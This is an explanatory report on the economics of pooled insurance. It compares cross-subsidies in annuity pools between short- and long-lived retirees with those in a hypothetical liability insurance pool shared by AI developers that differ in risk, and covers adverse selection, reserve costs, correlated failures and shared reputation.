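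The table applies this to retirees aged 65. Men and women are in separate pools, each priced for people with the median income.

| Income group | Expected further years | Coefficient of variation | Own fair price of $1 a year | Pool price relative to own fair price | Gain at own fair price | Gain at pool price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, lowest | 14.8 | 61% | $11.15 | +33% | 84% | 38% |
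| Men, median | 21.2 | 47% | $14.86 | 0% | 51% | 51% |
| Men, highest | 30.1 | 39% | $18.93 | −22% | 33% | 70% |
| Women, lowest | 22.8 | 57% | $15.23 | +11% | 62% | 47% |
| Women, median | 25.3 | 43% | $16.86 | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| Women, highest | 29.7 | 36% | $18.89 | −11% | 31% | 47% |

Everyone gains compared with having no annuity, but the poorest men would do much better in a pool of their own. Public pensions usually charge men and women the same price, which would reduce the poorest men's gain further, to 22 percent if everyone paid the women's price of $16.86. A pool in which richer people hold larger annuities would also have to charge more than the median price to break even. Still, the poorest men would gain at any price below $20.54, which is higher than even the richest men's fair price.

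Only a much sicker retiree would reach the limit. Suppose a man faces a constant death rate of 22.5 percent a year, which gives him a life expectancy of about four and a half years. His fair price is $3.92, but Milevsky's formula implies that he would roughly break even at the men's pool price of $14.86. He can pay almost four times his fair price without losing because he still has a 3 percent chance of living another 15 years. Simon, who is certain to live exactly 10 years, would lose at any price above his fair price.

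These results leave out administrative costs and any wish to leave money to others, both of which make annuities less attractive. Administrative costs come on top of the implicit loading, and the poorest men's gain would disappear if these costs raised the pool price by 38 percent. Milevsky also reports that the gain is barely positive for low-income people who are less risk-averse and already have a large pension.

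### Compulsory annuities in the United States

In *Redistribution and Insurance*, Brown (2002) asked whether a compulsory annuity at a uniform price would hurt Americans with short life expectancies. Brown simulated a mandate for people who were 22 in 2000 and would retire at 67, and estimated death rates by sex, race, ethnicity and education from a national survey linked to death certificates.

In purely financial terms, the transfers were large. For each dollar spent on an inflation-proof annuity, black men who had not finished high school could expect back 80 cents, and white women with a college degree $1.11. But when Brown included the value of the insurance, both groups gained. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the annuity was worth a 30 percent increase in wealth to the men and 47 percent to the women. At γ = 5, the gains were 53 and 59 percent. Adding administrative costs of 8 percent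 reduced the men's gain at γ = 1 to 19 percent.

The cross-subsidy still matters to the people who pay it. If each group had paid its own fair price, the least-educated black men would have gained 63 percent at a γ of 1, and college-educated white women would have gained 32 percent. Under the uniform price, the men lost about half of their potential gain.

A simple two-period version of Brown's model helps to explain why even an unfair annuity can be worth having. Suppose a retiree has a probability P of living to the second period and can buy $1 of income for that period at a price φ, payable only if they are alive. With logarithmic utility and no interest, annuity equivalent wealth is

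φ^(−P/(1 + P)).

This is above 1 whenever φ is below 1. Compared with saving a whole dollar for every dollar of later spending, a retiree with a 50 percent chance of survival gains 26 percent at the fair price of 50 cents and still gains 8 percent at 80 cents.

In this version, retirees choose how much later income to buy. They have no such choice in a pension with level payments, so short-lived members can end up buying more income for their nineties than they want. That is why a large enough loading can leave them worse off in Milevsky's model.

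Brown's groups also differed less in life expectancy than Americans at opposite ends of the income scale. Life expectancies at 67 differed by less than four years among the men, whereas Milevsky cites newer data by income that suggest a gap of 10 to 15 years. Milevsky's calculations were partly a test of whether Brown's conclusion would hold with the wider gap, and it did under the same assumption about bequests.

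The result looks weaker once retirees have other protection. Gong and Webb (2008), in *Mortality Heterogeneity and the Distributional Consequences of Mandatory Annuitization*, used a survey of older Americans and accounted for the annuities they already had and how married couples share longevity risk. If one spouse dies early, the other can live on the remaining savings. They found substantial redistribution away from disadvantaged groups, even after including the value of insurance. A couple with Social Security needs another annuity less, but would still pay the implicit loading on it.

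Changing the form of the annuity can reduce the transfer, though the people it is meant to help may not benefit. For example, a guarantee continues payments for a set number of years even if the retiree dies. In Brown's simulations, a 20-year guarantee raised the expected return for the least-educated black men from 80 to almost 96 cents per dollar. But it also lowered the income paid to the living, and because money left to heirs has no value in the model, these men's gain at a γ of 1 fell from 30 to 8 percent. *Differential Mortality and the Value of Individual Account Retirement Annuities* (Brown, 2002) does include the guarantee's value. In that paper, combining a guarantee with full benefits for a surviving spouse cut the largest expected loss to 2 percent of the account balance, but again significantly lowered retirees' own benefits.

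### How British retirees chose

The British annuity market offers evidence of what people chose, which can be compared with Brown and Milevsky's calculations of what people ought to prefer. For many years, people in the UK with tax-favoured pension savings had to convert most of those savings into an annuity but could choose what kind. Others could buy an annuity voluntarily with ordinary savings.

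*Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Finkelstein and Poterba, 2004) studied 42,054 annuities that one large British insurer sold between 1981 and 1998. About nine-tenths of them were compulsory. The insurer set prices by age and sex alone, so buyers often knew more about their life expectancy than the price reflected.

People with short life expectancies can stay out of a voluntary market, and many seem to have. A typical 65-year-old man who bought an annuity voluntarily had a life expectancy 20 percent longer than that of the average man his age. Finkelstein and Poterba estimated in earlier work that this kind of selection raised average prices about half as much in the compulsory market as in the voluntary one.

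The type of annuity that compulsory buyers chose was also related to how long they lived. About 11 percent died within five years of buying. Those who chose payments that rose by a fixed percentage each year were 7.2 percentage points less likely to die in that time than similar buyers of level payments, a larger difference than the 4.4 points between men and women. This is what adverse selection predicts, because rising payments are a better deal for people who expect to live longer. People who chose 10-year guarantees died sooner than those with no guarantee.

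The insurer's prices partly reflected these differences. For someone with average life expectancy, inflation-linked annuities in the compulsory market cost about 10 pence more per pound of premium than level ones, and guaranteed annuities cost about 1 penny less.

However, there was almost no sign that long-lived people bought larger annuities. In the compulsory market, buyers whose payments were one standard deviation larger had a death rate only 5 percent lower. A researcher who tested for adverse selection in the usual way, by looking only at the amount of cover, would have missed most of it.

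Moral hazard could also explain this, since an annuity might give people a reason to look after themselves, but annuity income was less than a fifth of these retirees' income, so the effect is probably small. People in poor health may also care more about leaving money to a spouse. Either way, the guarantee attracts buyers who die sooner, and the insurer has to take that into account.

Competition can also produce new kinds of annuity. In 1956 a tax change made annuities cheaper in Britain. *Adverse selection in the UK annuity market and the 1956 Finance Act* finds some evidence that the lower price attracted buyers with higher mortality, as the theory predicts. The change also encouraged insurers to develop annuities whose buyers revealed by their choice that they expected to die sooner, so the market moved from a pooling equilibrium to a separating one.

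### Why a mandate could help or hurt

If guarantees mostly attract people who expect to die early, the obvious remedy is to make everyone take the same one. *Optimal Mandates and the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information* (Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf, 2010) estimates the effect of doing so. It uses data on more than 9,000 customers of a large British insurer who were required to buy an annuity but could choose a guarantee of 5 years, 10 years or none. About 87 percent chose 5 years, 10 percent chose none and 3 percent chose 10 years.

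Someone who chooses a long guarantee may expect to die soon, or may care a lot about what their family inherits. To separate these motives, Einav and colleagues used later deaths to estimate the spread of life expectancies, then worked out which preferences would explain people's choices. They estimated that if insurers had known each buyer's life expectancy and priced accordingly, everyone would have chosen a 10-year guarantee. Private information therefore cost buyers about £127 million a year, or 2 percent of the money converted into annuities.

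The effect of a mandate depended entirely on which guarantee it required:

| Guarantee required | Estimated change in welfare per year |
|---|---|
| None | −£107 million |
| 5 years | +£2 million |
| 10 years | +£127 million |

In the simplest insurance models, the best mandate is full cover for everyone. Theory doesn't settle which guarantee length to require here, because a longer guarantee protects heirs but reduces the retiree's own income, and people weigh the two differently. Requiring the most popular length would have achieved almost nothing. A 10-year guarantee was best under every alternative assumption tested, but the estimated cost of private information varied with the assumptions, from £111 million to £244 million.

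The same study casts doubt on the large gains that Brown and Milevsky found. The average buyer's gain over having no annuity was only 0.16 percent of total wealth, and the average 60-year-old man was slightly worse off. Part of the difference comes from the model's assumption that people convert only a fifth of their wealth, but its estimate that they care a good deal about what they leave behind also matters. When Einav and colleagues assumed instead that 65-year-old men converted everything and did not care about bequests, the gain rose to 36 percent. So the case that low-risk retirees benefit from a shared pool depends heavily on how much they want to leave to their heirs, which is hard to observe.

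### Funds that pay according to mortality

In a pooled annuity fund, also called a tontine, no insurer guarantees the income. When a member dies, the survivors share that member's account. The fund can make this fair to people with unequal life expectancies by giving larger shares to those more likely to die.

When members who die forfeit their accounts to the survivors, a member with probability p of dying during the year breaks even on average if they receive p/(1 − p) of their own account for surviving. *Spouse-Protected Tontines* (2026) uses this condition. If each member had $100,000, one with a 10 percent chance of dying would receive $11,111 for surviving the year and one with a 1 percent chance would receive $1,010, so neither would subsidise the other on average.

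But the money has to come from members who die, and a small fund may have too few deaths one year and too many the next. *Decentralized Annuity* (2025) shows that a fair tontine is practically impossible with only two members. If the survivor takes everything, each member must contribute in proportion to their chance of outliving the other, and those chances keep changing as they age. *Actuarial fairness and solidarity in pooled annuity funds* (2013) compared several sharing rules and found that any cross-subsidies they created were financially significant only in very small or very mixed groups.

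Unequal savings cause a separate problem. In a fund where some members have £100,000 and others £1 million, the order in which people die affects everyone's income. According to *Wealth heterogeneity in a closed pooled annuity fund* (2021), some members would get a steadier income by leaving to form their own fund, even if everyone had the same life expectancy. The paper suggests that new funds might set limits on members' savings.

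There may be no single right way to share the money. Dhaene (2024), in *Egalitarian Pooling and Sharing of Longevity Risk*, sets out a range of rules for members who differ in both wealth and health, and argues that the choice depends on how much solidarity the members feel. Public schemes often ignore these differences. China's pension system, for example, converts savings into a monthly income using a number that depends only on age. *Mortality Heterogeneity and Actuarial Fairness in China's Notional Defined Contribution Pension System* (2026) uses differences in mortality by income to measure how unfair the result is.

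Another response is to separate the groups. *Equitable Longevity Risk Sharing* (2025) argues for a separate pension plan for First Nations, Indigenous peoples in Canada, because members of a mixed plan who die earlier subsidize those who live longer. A separate plan could pay First Nations members a higher income for the same contributions, provided it had enough members to keep that income steady.

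## How large could the cross-subsidy between AI developers be, and when would the safest accept it?

In Milevsky's calculations, the poorest retirees gain from a shared pool even though they overpay. A careful AI developer would also overpay in a pool with careless ones. Whether it would still gain depends on how much it overpays and how much the cover saves it.

### Three developers, one premium

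In an invented example, three developers, A, B and C, each need $2 billion of cover. Each year, a developer has either no claim or one claim that uses up the full $2 billion. The chance of a claim is 0.5 percent for A, 1 percent for B and 3 percent for C. The pool has no running costs and charges all three the same premium, set to just cover expected claims.

| Developer | Yearly chance of a claim | Fair premium | Uniform premium | Implicit loading | Loading as a share of fair premium |
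|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million | 200% |
| B | 1% | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million | 50% |
| C | 3% | $60 million | $30 million | −$30 million | −50% |

C gets its cover at half price, and A pays for two-thirds of the discount.

Now suppose members can leave. If A leaves, the other two have combined expected claims of $80 million, so the premium rises to $40 million each, and B's overpayment grows from $10 million to $20 million. If B leaves too, C pays its own fair premium of $60 million.

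This unravelling rests on several assumptions. Each developer knows its own chance of a claim, but the pool cannot use that information to set prices. Members buy the full $2 billion of cover or nothing, and those who leave owe nothing for later claims. A and B value the cover at exactly its expected payout, so they leave if the price is even slightly higher. The last assumption is the least realistic, since a company that thought this way would never buy insurance from a profit-making insurer.

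A member's implicit loading equals the amount of cover multiplied by the gap between the pool's average chance of a claim and the member's own. Raising the cover to $20 billion would therefore raise A's loading from $20 million to $200 million a year. In a pool this small, the safest member's loading also depends heavily on the riskiest member. At the original cover, reducing C's chance of a claim from 3 percent to 1.5 percent would cut A's loading to $10 million, while adding two more developers as safe as A would cut it only to $12 million.

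### When a solvent developer would stay

A developer that leaves the pool still needs a way to pay a $2 billion claim. Suppose it has enough assets to do so, since a firm that could not pay would have different reasons for going without cover. It could keep $2 billion in safe, easily sold investments, which would probably earn less than other uses of the money. Or it could pay a bank a yearly fee for the right to borrow $2 billion at short notice. Either arrangement has a yearly cost, k, expressed as a fraction of the amount kept available.

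If L is the amount of cover and p is the developer's chance of a claim, going without insurance costs pL in expected claims and kL to keep the money ready. Staying in the pool costs the premium, P. The developer stays if

P ≤ pL + kL, or equivalently k ≥ P/L − p.

The uniform premium is 1.5 percent of the cover, so A stays if k is at least 1.0 percent and B stays if k is at least 0.5 percent. C always stays, because it pays less than its expected claims.

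B's threshold applies only while A is a member. After A leaves, the premium is $40 million and B stays only if k is at least 1.0 percent, the same threshold that A faced. If k is 0.8 percent for everyone, B would stay if A did, but A leaves and B follows. If k is the same for every member, this pool keeps either all its members or none. If keeping money ready costs B more than it costs A, B might stay after A leaves and pay twice its fair premium.

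The condition also overstates the benefit of pooling, because it treats the pool's own capital as free. The pool also needs $2 billion in reserve in case a member claims in the first year. If it pays the same k for that money and splits the cost three ways, A's threshold rises to 1.5 percent. The members still save money, because one shared reserve of $2 billion replaces three separate ones. If claims are independent, two or more developers would claim in the same year only about once in 2,000 years. But if one flaw could cause claims against all three at once, the pool would need $6 billion to cover them. Each member's share would then cost as much as its own reserve, and A would never gain by staying.

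There are no good public estimates of k for an AI developer. It could be close to zero for a company with a lot of idle cash, because the company would hold the money anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed for its share offering, so a $2 billion reserve would take about 1.5 percent of its cash. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to the same filing, so the cash may not stay idle for long.

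Some developers have already considered going without an outside insurer. The trade publication Carrier Management (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover its own losses and had discussed forming a captive. A captive would make such a reserve more formal, but OpenAI would still bear the losses. One source in the report also said that OpenAI's existing cover was much lower than the $300 million often attributed to it.

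A mandate might still allow this option. Some US car insurance laws exempt owners from buying a policy if they show that they can pay for an accident. If an AI law did the same, the richest developers could leave the pool whether or not they were the safest.

A could also leave for a commercial insurer that recognised it as safe and charged less than $30 million, or 1.5 percent of the cover. In a rough estimate of all US property and casualty cover, Trout assumes that premiums average 2 to 3 percent of the amount insured. At that rate, A's policy would cost $40 million to $60 million, more than the pool charges. But the average includes many car and home policies, where claims are common, so it is weak evidence about the price of covering an event expected once in 200 years. Uncertainty about the odds would raise the price a commercial insurer charged A.

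### Are safe developers like short-lived retirees?

Milevsky's poorest men can accept a loading partly because their remaining lifespans vary a lot relative to their average length. Developer A seems to be in a similar position, because its losses vary more than developer C's as a share of their average, though less in dollars.

A loss of L with probability p has a standard deviation of L√(p(1 − p)). Dividing this by the expected loss, pL, gives the coefficient of variation, √((1 − p)/p). It is 14.1 for A and 5.7 for C, a much wider gap than the one between Milevsky's poorest and richest men.

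However, this doesn't by itself make A keener to insure. In a common model of risk aversion, called mean-variance preferences, a buyer will pay more than the expected loss by an amount proportional to the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. If a measures the buyer's risk aversion, the largest loading it will accept is

(a/2) × L²p(1 − p).

As a share of the expected loss, this is

(a/2) × L(1 − p).

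Only 1 − p differs between the three developers. It is 0.995 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.97 for C, so all three would accept almost the same percentage loading. A's squared coefficient of variation is about six times C's, but A's expected loss is a sixth of C's, and the two differences nearly cancel out. But the pool charges A a loading of 200 percent and gives C a discount.

Companies also differ from retirees in how much of their wealth is at stake. An annuity may take most of a retiree's savings, whereas a $2 billion claim is a small part of a large developer's wealth. Suppose A is worth $100 billion and is as risk-averse as the retirees in Milevsky's main results. It would pay at most about $10.3 million for insurance, which is $0.3 million more than its expected loss, but the pool charges $20 million. For A to accept the uniform premium out of risk aversion, it would have to be worth no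 more than about $4 billion, in which case a claim would take half its wealth. For B, the limit is about $8.5 billion.

The cost of keeping a reserve is the same for all three developers, so as a share of expected loss it is largest for A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of yearly loss | $141 million | $199 million | $341 million |
| Coefficient of variation | 14.1 | 9.9 | 5.7 |
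| Loading the pool charges | 200% | 50% | −50% |
| Largest loading accepted by a risk-averse $100 billion company | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Largest loading accepted if a reserve costs 1% a year | 200% | 100% | 33% |

The reserve is the better parallel with retirement. A retiree without an annuity has to keep money for years they will probably not live to see, and A has to keep $2 billion for a claim it will probably never face. Both may accept a large percentage loading to avoid this. So the result for retirees could also apply to a developer that finds it expensive to keep money ready, but probably not to one that merely dislikes risk.

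### Why companies buy insurance

A large company may not be even mildly risk-averse. Mayers and Smith (1982), in *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance*, argued that risk aversion cannot explain why companies with many shareholders insure. Shareholders can spread their money over hundreds of companies, so one company's accident hardly affects them, and they have no reason to want that company to pay more than its expected loss for insurance. Main (1982), in *Business Insurance and Large, Widely-Held Corporations*, called it a puzzle that such companies buy insurance.

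Yet companies buy a lot of insurance. Commercial policies brought in 45.8 percent of net premiums in 2013, according to *Synopsis Mayers and Smith*, Seigfreid's summary of the Mayers and Smith paper. The paper's explanation is that insurance can save a company money even if its owners don't fear risk. Some of these savings would matter to A more than others.

Insurance can prevent a bankruptcy, which is expensive in itself. Suppose an uninsured claim would cost the developer a further D dollars through legal fees, lost customers or a hurried sale of assets. Avoiding this loss is worth pD a year. To justify A's $20 million loading, D would have to be at least $4 billion, twice the size of the claim. For B, it would have to be at least $1 billion. The safest member again needs the largest benefit to justify staying, because it is the least likely to suffer the loss.

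Bankruptcy would also cost the owners any profits they could have expected later, so D could be enormous for a fast-growing company that a claim would bankrupt. In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI startups, although Anthropic might be able to raise more money. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand, so it could pay that amount, and a $2 billion claim would not come close to bankrupting it. Bankruptcy costs therefore give a small developer more reason to stay in the pool than they give Anthropic.

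Debt can give a company a reason to insure even when bankruptcy is unlikely. After an accident, the shareholders of a heavily indebted company may refuse to pay for worthwhile repairs because much of the benefit would go to lenders. Insurance can solve this problem, and lenders often require it. Arnold (2023), in *Corporate Insurance with Safety Loadings*, corrects an earlier claim that companies buy such insurance only when their debts are high. In the model, a company with a small amount of risky debt generally insures, but whether a company with a lot of debt does so depends on the loading. The argument mainly concerns damage to a company's own property, so it applies only loosely to an AI developer's liability to others.

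Insurers also handle claims and advise on preventing them. Trout thinks services like these explain why large companies with well-spread risks still buy insurance. But having an insurer process claims saves the most for a company with many claims, and A expects one every 200 years. A would do better to hire its own lawyers and safety consultants than to pay $20 million a year to use the pool's.

Monitoring may be worth more to A. Seigfreid reports Mayers and Smith's argument that an insurer can check on managers for the owners' benefit, which gives the company another reason to insure. A careful developer might value an outside inspection that proved its care to customers or regulators. Paying a uniform premium doesn't prove that A is careful, because C pays it too, so A would benefit only if the pool published its findings or refused to admit careless developers.

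The tax benefit of insurance is smaller. A profitable company can deduct its premiums each year, but a very large loss might exceed the income it could be deducted from. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, the deduction for a $2 billion loss is worth $420 million. Even if A could never use any of that deduction, insurance would save A an average of only 0.5 percent of the $420 million, or $2.1 million, a year.

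A shareholder can own hundreds of companies, but a manager usually has one job and one reputation, and might overpay for insurance to protect them. Insurance purchases may also depend on who owns the company. Mayers and Smith (1990), in *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance*, tested the theory on insurers, whose purchases of reinsurance are on public record, and found that these depended partly on ownership. Founders with most of their wealth in one AI developer may want more insurance than ordinary shareholders would, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders will largely keep control of the company. But founders in control can also choose less insurance if they are overconfident. Trout cites research showing that managers, like consumers, tend to neglect very rare disasters.

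These explanations are hard to rank. *Firm's demand for insurance* notes that there is still no single coherent theory of why companies insure, and studies disagree about which reasons matter most.

### How companies respond to price

Evidence on what insurance companies buy is mixed news for a pool. In *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2015) studied how large US companies bought property and terrorism insurance. An earlier version of the study used data on more than 1,800 companies. Demand for both kinds of cover was price-inelastic, meaning that a 10 percent price rise reduced purchases by less than 10 percent. Demand for terrorism cover, the closer comparison with AI catastrophes, was less sensitive to price than demand for property cover.

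This suggests that a moderate loading would not make many companies leave. B might tolerate 50 percent, but such estimates cannot safely predict the effect of an increase as large as A's 200 percent. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also found that companies better able to bear their own losses bought less insurance, and that this effect was stronger for terrorism insurance. A rich, safe developer would therefore be the most likely to leave, because it would face a large loading and could cover its own losses.

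But $20 million a year is trivial for a company with $131 billion on hand. A developer might pay it to avoid a dispute with regulators, or because its executives didn't think it worth contesting. The cross-subsidy would be harder to ignore if the law required much more cover.

At $20 billion of cover, A would overpay by $200 million a year. The threshold for k would still be 1.0 percent, because the premium and the reserve both grow in proportion to the cover. But k would probably be higher, since the reserve would take about 15 percent of Anthropic's cash. Commercial insurance would also be harder to find. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies, and Carrier Management quotes a senior broker at Aon saying that insurers lack "enough capacity" for AI model providers. The safest developer might therefore be more willing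 to subsidise the others against a $20 billion loss than against a $2 billion one, provided the pool could raise enough money to pay the claim.

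## How does developer risk differ from differences in mortality?

In the example of developers A, B and C, each one's chance of a claim was fixed, much as a retiree's death rate is in Milevsky's calculations. But a developer can change its own risk, and its accidents can hurt other members as well as the public. Some of these differences make a shared price harder to sustain, and others give a safe developer more reason to stay in the pool.

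### Safety is a choice

Suppose five developers share a pool that divides its total expected losses equally among them. One member could spend $10 million a year on a safety measure that would cut its expected losses by $30 million. Its premium would fall by only $6 million, because the other four would get the rest of the saving. It would therefore decline, although the five together would be $20 million better off if it accepted. If all five face the same choice and decline, each saves $10 million on safety but pays $30 million more in premiums than if all had adopted the measure.

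With a uniform premium and five members, a safety measure pays for itself for the member that buys it only if it cuts that member's losses by at least five times its cost. A member that rejects a measure on this basis, even though it would cut losses by $30 million, would buy it if its premium followed its own risk, because it would then save the full $30 million. The member would also buy the measure if it had to bear more than a sixth of its losses directly, with the pool covering the rest.

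A cross-subsidy calculated from today's risks could therefore be too low. If a uniform premium made C less careful and raised its yearly chance of a claim from 3 to 4 percent, A's implicit loading would rise from $20 million to about $27 million.

Developers would still have other reasons to take care, such as losses above the policy limit. Trout also cites an experiment in which insurance reduced people's care less when the loss was very unlikely. This may be because people pay little attention to such risks even without insurance, which would make the finding less reassuring.

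Developers' choices seem to affect their risk a lot. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar age and capability. The results varied dramatically between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed. The same report describes how malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists studied past claims and worked out safer practices, which insurers rewarded with premium cuts of 15 to 25 percent. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. If an AI pool had even part of that effect, it would matter far more than any cross-subsidy between developers.

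Insurance may also affect mortality, if an annuity leads people to look after their health. Two recent studies test this in Chile, where retirees with enough savings choose between an annuity and gradual withdrawals from their own account.

Larrain, Previtero and Severino (2026), in *The Effect of Annuities on Longevity*, followed about 600,000 Chilean retirees. To separate any effect of annuities from adverse selection, they used the fact that retirees buy fewer annuities after their pension fund has done well. They estimated that annuities reduced average mortality by 2.55 percentage points over five years and 3.62 over ten. The effect was stronger for people who retired just before poor market returns, which suggests that a steady income spared them some stress. In a separate survey, people with annuities had more preventive care visits.

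In *Annuitisation and Mortality*, Fajnzylber, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) used records from the same Chilean system but found that annuitising had no significant effect on survival up to 15 years after retirement. They relied on monthly changes in the generosity of annuities relative to withdrawals. They also show that annuitising could in theory either lengthen or shorten lives, because an annuity with high charges leaves retirees less money to spend on their health.

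These results conflict less than they appear to. For men, Fajnzylber and colleagues estimate that an annuity raises the chance of surviving five years by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.6 to 4.2. The effect Larrain and colleagues found would fit within that range, although the two studies measure mortality somewhat differently. The larger estimate also depends heavily on the period used to measure fund returns. Using 12 months instead of six doubles the ten-year effect, and using three months makes it statistically insignificant.

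Even if the larger estimate is right, annuities change mortality by only a few percentage points. Developers can probably change their risk by much more, so predictions that treat risk as fixed are less reliable for developers than for retirees.

### Few members, shared failures

A pool steadies losses less when it has few members or when they tend to claim together. Suppose each member's yearly loss has a standard deviation of s, and r is the correlation between any two members' losses. The average loss of n members then has a standard deviation of

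s × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n).

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45s | 0.46s | 0.72s | 0.77s |
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.33s | 0.68s | 0.74s |
| 10,000 | 0.01s | 0.10s | 0.63s | 0.71s |

If members have the same small chance of a claim, the correlation r between two members' claims is roughly the chance that one claims in a year when the other does. When r is 0.5, a pool of five developers removes less than a quarter of the spread that each would face alone, and a pool twice that size removes little more. A pool of ten thousand retirees whose deaths are independent removes 99 percent of the spread.

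Correlation does not change expected claims, so A's loading stays the same. But it requires the pool to hold more capital, which makes A more likely to leave.

Shared failures also make members' risks more alike. Suppose a flaw common to all three developers adds 1 percentage point to each one's yearly chance of a claim. A's fair premium for $2 billion of cover rises from $10 million to $30 million, and the uniform premium rises from $30 million to $50 million. A still overpays by $20 million, but that is now 67 percent of its fair premium instead of 200 percent. The cross-subsidy becomes smaller relative to the cost of cover as shared flaws account for more of the risk.

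Most writing on correlated AI losses concerns the businesses that use models. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a faulty shared model can cause claims without an outside event such as a hurricane. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines the effect of a shared model on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It estimates that a single agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover its financial losses in all but the worst 1 percent of cases. With 256 agents, the figure falls to $153 each if they are independent, but only to $782 each if they all share a base model.

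In a pool of developers, failures like these would mostly make one member's claim bigger. Members' claims are correlated only if different companies' models fail together, and there is some evidence that they do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The three companies probably train on much of the same internet text and fine-tune their models in similar ways. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.40 between models from different families. At that level, ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

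*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models' errors were more correlated, which is a problem for a pool of frontier developers. Adding more companies may also diversify the pool less than their number suggests, because models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026).

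None of these studies measured insured losses, and two models can miss the same hard question without being likely to cause the same accident. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the choice of models and questions, and with the definition of independence. Using 0.40 or 0.82 in the formula as an estimate for claims would be a mistake.

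Court rulings and hacking are more direct reasons to expect claims against many developers at once. Trout and colleagues note that one ruling could expand every developer's liability, and that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Hackers might also find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards of many companies' models. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, none has caused a major loss, and developers can patch weaknesses quickly. The correlation between developers' claims seems likely to be well above zero, but nobody knows how large it is.

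Retirees' lifespans are not independent either. According to Larrain and colleagues, life expectancy in Chile rose from 55 years for people born in the 1950s to 80 for those born in the 2020s. An insurer that fails to foresee such a rise loses money on almost all its annuities. In the table, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the spread of a 10,000-member pool ten times larger. But lifespans usually rise slowly enough for insurers to change the price of new annuities, while a newly discovered jailbreak could affect several developers on the same day.

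### The money goes to outsiders

An annuity pays the retiree who buys it, but a developer's liability insurance pays victims, so the insurance can be worth far more than the developer would pay for it.

Suppose a developer has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage but could pay only $500 million. Without insurance, it expects to pay $2.5 million a year, so a purely self-interested, risk-neutral developer would pay about that much for full cover. Providing the policy costs $11 million a year, made up of $10 million in expected damage and $1 million in running costs. If we value the policy at what the developer would pay, it wastes $8.5 million a year.

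But the policy would also give victims an extra $7.5 million a year on average, bringing the total benefit to $10 million. The policy is therefore worth having if the certainty of being paid is worth more than $1 million a year to victims, or if it makes the developer sufficiently more careful.

This argument is weaker for a developer that could pay the whole claim, because its victims would be compensated whether or not it belonged to the pool. If a rich, safe developer left, the public might therefore lose little directly, though premiums would rise for the remaining members. If a poorly funded developer left, its victims could lose most of their compensation.

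A developer's liability also differs from the harm it causes. Trout points out that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, and cites evidence that cyber insurers have cut claims by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. A developer that is good at avoiding lawsuits would look like a low-risk member of the pool and could correctly complain that it was subsidising the others, even if its models were no safer than theirs. Annuity insurers do not have this problem because a death is hard to dispute.

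Outsiders may also respond to the insurance. Trout mentions anecdotal evidence that kidnappings fell where governments banned kidnap insurance, presumably because kidnappers expected smaller ransoms. Similarly, a pool known to hold billions of dollars might attract more lawsuits against AI developers, including the careful ones.

### A shared reputation

One developer's accident could hurt the whole industry, whereas one retiree's long life does not damage another's health. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, all US reactor operators faced a public and regulatory backlash. According to Trout, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practices at both companies. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several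 years, including those not involved.

This gives A a reason to care about C's safety whether or not they share a pool. Suppose an accident at C would cost A $1 billion in lost business and new regulation. At C's 3 percent risk, A expects to lose $30 million a year. If the pool's inspectors could halve C's risk, A's expected loss would fall by $15 million. A's premium would also fall by $10 million, leaving a loading of $10 million. A would then gain more from the pool's supervision of C than it lost through the cross-subsidy.

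However, A could get the $15 million without joining. It would do best if C joined a strict pool while A stayed out and avoided the loading. B has the same incentive, and C has little reason to invite inspectors on its own. Shared reputation therefore strengthens the case for a mandate more than it strengthens any developer's reason to join voluntarily. A also gets none of this benefit if the pool collects premiums without making C safer, because liability insurance does not pay for A's lost customers.

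The comparison with nuclear power may not hold. If customers can tell developers apart, an accident at C might send business to A. Trout thinks buyers can judge everyday reliability fairly well, but business customers find it much harder to foresee the consequences of using AI widely. No AI accident has yet turned the public against the whole industry the way Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, so there is no direct evidence of how large the effect would be.

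### Paying a rival

A retiree who dies early subsidises strangers, whereas A would be subsidising a competitor, which may bother it more than the amount suggests. C's $30 million discount may not change how C competes, though, if it is a fixed sum and C can already raise all the money it wants. The discount would make C's owners richer but give C no new reason to cut its prices or train a larger model.

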